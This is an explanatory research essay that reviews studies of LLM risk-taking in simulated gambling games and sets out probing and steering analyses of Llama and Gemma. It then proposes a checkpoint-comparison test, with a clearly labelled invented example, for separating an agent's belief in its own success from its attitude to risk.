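Probes for expected success don't measure an agent's willingness to take risks, which also affects its decisions. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied this willingness with a simulated slot machine, then looked for its source inside two of the models. They use "addiction-like" only to describe patterns of behaviour and don't claim that a model feels a craving.

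Each game started with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the model lost 10 cents per dollar bet on average, and its best strategy was to stop immediately. In one condition every bet was $10, and in the other the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100. Six post-trained models played 1,600 games in each condition. With fixed bets, 0% to 3.1% of a model's games ended in bankruptcy. When models chose their own bets, the share ranged from 5.4% for Gemma 2 9B to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

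Free betting also allowed larger bets, so Lee and colleagues ran a control in which both conditions had the same maximum. The fixed condition always bet the maximum, while the free condition allowed anything up to it. Averaged over three proprietary models, bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher with free bets. A further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed which freedom made the difference:

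| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

Bankruptcy was most common where the average bet was smallest. When Llama could change its bet after a loss, it always bet again, and a long series of moderate bets on a losing game usually ends in bankruptcy. The bankruptcy rate therefore measures persistence more than a preference for large bets.

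It also mixes beliefs with risk attitude. Only a quarter of the prompts stated both the chance of winning and the payout, so in most games the model had to guess at least one of them. Some models wrote about "cold streaks", as if earlier results affected the next one. When Lee and colleagues told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best, bankruptcy when the models could choose their bet sizes fell from 82% to 47% for Llama, from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to 0% for Gemma. Much of the betting may have come from failing to work out that players lose money on average. But the added sentence is close to an instruction to stop, and the models may have followed it as one.

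The second game controls the odds better. Each round offered a safe exit and three gambles, and the prompt stated every probability and payout. For the two open-weight models, the gambles paid 9 times the stake with a 10% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, or 1.8 times with a 50% chance. At these odds, all three lose 10% of the stake on average, so their average payoffs give no reason to choose one over another.

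Telling models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate in this game from about 19% to 36%, averaged over all six models. The share of choices that went to the highest-variance gamble rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. An instruction to maximize reward had no such effect. The rise in bankruptcy came mostly from the four proprietary models, whose rate increased by 24.5 percentage points. For Llama and Gemma together, the increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero.

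A target can make a bet with a low chance of winning reasonable, because a player who has $100 and cares only about reaching $500 gains nothing from a gamble that pays $180. The goal prompt may therefore have changed what the models were trying to achieve rather than how they weigh risk in general. But a fixed target would not explain why models raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of the games with that prompt.

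### Directions that predict a bet and directions that change it

Lee and colleagues next tested whether the hidden states of Llama and Gemma at the moment of decision predict how boldly the model will bet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. After they removed the effects of the current balance and the round number, a linear regression on 200 of these features predicted what share of its balance the model would bet.

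The features explained 17% of the remaining variance for Gemma on the slot machine and 11% for Llama. These predictions are weak, but they passed a shuffled-label control. A similar regression predicting whether Gemma raised its bet relative to its balance after a loss had an R² of 0.246. With labels shuffled among similar balances within each game, R² fell to −0.065, worse than always predicting the average.

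The researchers then shifted the hidden states along the direction the regression relied on. This changed the bets no more than shifts of the same size in random directions did, so the features correlated with risk but did not control it.

A second direction did change the bets. To build it, the researchers scored each bet by how much larger it was than usual for that balance and round, then subtracted the average hidden state in the lowest-scoring quarter of rounds from the average in the highest. Adding this direction across six layers raised the share of the balance that both models bet, and removing it lowered that share by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma and 5.2 for Llama. The researchers searched for the six layers where the effect was largest, which favours this result. In Gemma, directions from one game also changed behaviour in another in seven of ten combinations, one short of the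 pass mark the researchers had set in advance.

Researchers could use the first direction to monitor for risky behaviour, but only the second lets them intervene. Neither shows what the model is representing. A direction built from bold bets could represent a higher expected chance of winning, a wish to recover losses or a weaker dislike of risk, and researchers cannot distinguish between these using the slot machine when the prompt leaves out the odds.

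### Steering choices between gambles with stated odds

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a direction from gambles in which the prompt always gave the odds. They asked Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models that Lee and colleagues steered, to choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round, and a randomly generated one replaced the other. Over 3,000 rounds, the gambles that stayed most often showed what the model preferred. This works as a sampling method if the model accepts a new gamble z′ over the current one z with probability

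π(z′) ÷ (π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how strongly the model prefers each gamble. In the long run, the chain then visits each gamble in proportion to π.

The researchers recorded Gemma's hidden states as it judged each gamble separately and fitted a regression that predicts π from them. They used the regression weights as the steering vector and tested it on four new choices, such as one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. Adding the vector made Gemma more likely to take the risky option, and subtracting it made Gemma less likely to do so. A vector made from words for risk minus words for safety had little effect.

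The same vectors also changed how dangerous Gemma rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping or forging a signature, on a scale from 1 to 7. With the vector added, Gemma also described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense". A vector derived from gambles with known odds can therefore alter judgments of danger as well as choices, much as DPO towards a risk-seeking target did in the study by Wang, Li and Chen.

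One reason may be that the vector represents how attractive a gamble is. Anyone who prefers more money to less will prefer gambles with a higher chance of $100, so π depends on average payoff as well as on risk attitude. Steering changed choices most at layer 39 and danger ratings most at layer 8, which suggests the two effects are at least partly separable. To isolate risk attitude, researchers would need to show that steering changes choices while the model still reports and uses the stated odds correctly.

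### A test around one training stage

None of these studies measured both expected success and risk attitude before and after preference training, but a new test could do so by combining their methods.

A comparison would start with two checkpoints from before and after a single training stage, such as an SFT checkpoint and the same model after DPO. Repeating the stage with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. Both checkpoints would need the same prompts and the same limit on reasoning length, since longer reasoning alone can make a probe less accurate.

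Each checkpoint would attempt the same tasks many times to measure its actual success rate on each. Both would also read the same set of right and wrong answers to those tasks, always in the user's turn. Because the answers and their labels are the same for both, a difference between the checkpoints cannot come from one having written better answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same task also removes the effect of task difficulty.

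Researchers would fit a probe for expected success to the earlier checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the later one, where they would also fit a new probe. The new probe measures how much information about success remains, but it hides any general optimism. The original probe can reveal that optimism because its scale comes from the earlier checkpoint, though its average can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a general shift in the hidden states. To estimate how much change to expect from such a shift alone, researchers would train many probes on shuffled labels at the earlier checkpoint, apply them unchanged to the later one, and measure how far their averages move.

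The comparison should use tasks on which both checkpoints have the same actual success rate. A few attempts give only a noisy estimate of that rate, and picking tasks because their estimates happen to match would introduce a bias. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the attempts to choose the tasks and the other half to check the match. The probe should also outperform predictors based on the task's text and on other models' success rates. Otherwise, it may only be measuring task difficulty.

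Steering, which adds the probe's direction to the model's activations, would test whether the model uses the estimate. If steering raises stated confidence and makes the agent attempt more tasks, while adding random directions of the same size does not, the probe's direction influences both. If the same amount of steering changes stated confidence much more after training than before, stated confidence has become more sensitive to that direction.

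Two kinds of bet would separate an agent's belief about its chance of success from its attitude to risk. In the equal-prize bet, the agent chooses between $100 if its own attempt succeeds and $100 with a known chance k. Because the prizes are equal, its choice shows whether it thinks its chance of success is above or below k. In the second bet, it chooses between a sure amount and a 50% chance of $100, which shows its attitude to risk. The agent should make both choices without first writing down a number for its confidence.

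### An invented example

Suppose both checkpoints succeed on 50% of their attempts at a matched set of tasks. The figures below are made up. They show what the test would find if training had changed only one thing:

| Measure | Before training | Estimate changed | Readout changed | Risk attitude changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average estimate from the frozen probe | 50% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
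| AUROC of a newly fitted probe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| Known chance k judged equal to an attempt | 50% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Sure amount judged equal to a 50% chance of $100 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $60 |
| Sure amount judged equal to $100 for a successful attempt | $40 | $60 | $40 | $60 |

The bottom row shows what a developer would notice in practice. Before training, the agent hands a task back if offered a sure $50. Afterwards, it turns down the $50 and attempts the task, either because it now believes it will succeed 68% of the time or because it has become risk-seeking. (The amounts assume that utility is a power of the payoff.) The choice alone doesn't show which change occurred. The frozen probe and the equal-prize bet would reveal a changed belief, and the gamble with known odds would reveal a changed risk attitude.

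Stated confidence is similarly ambiguous, because it rises to 78% whether the estimate or the readout has changed. If only the readout has changed, the frozen probe's output and all the bets stay the same.

Training could also damage the estimate without making it more optimistic. The new probe's AUROC would then fall, for example from 0.75 to 0.62. If only the frozen probe's AUROC fell, its average would be unreliable, and the equal-prize bet would be better evidence of optimism.

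Real training may change several of these at once, and detecting small changes would require a lot of data. With 142 tasks that had both successes and failures, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had a standard error of 0.019 for the within-task AUROC. If two checkpoints had independent errors of that size, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.08 between them. Testing both on the same answers should make smaller differences detectable, because some of the error would cancel out.
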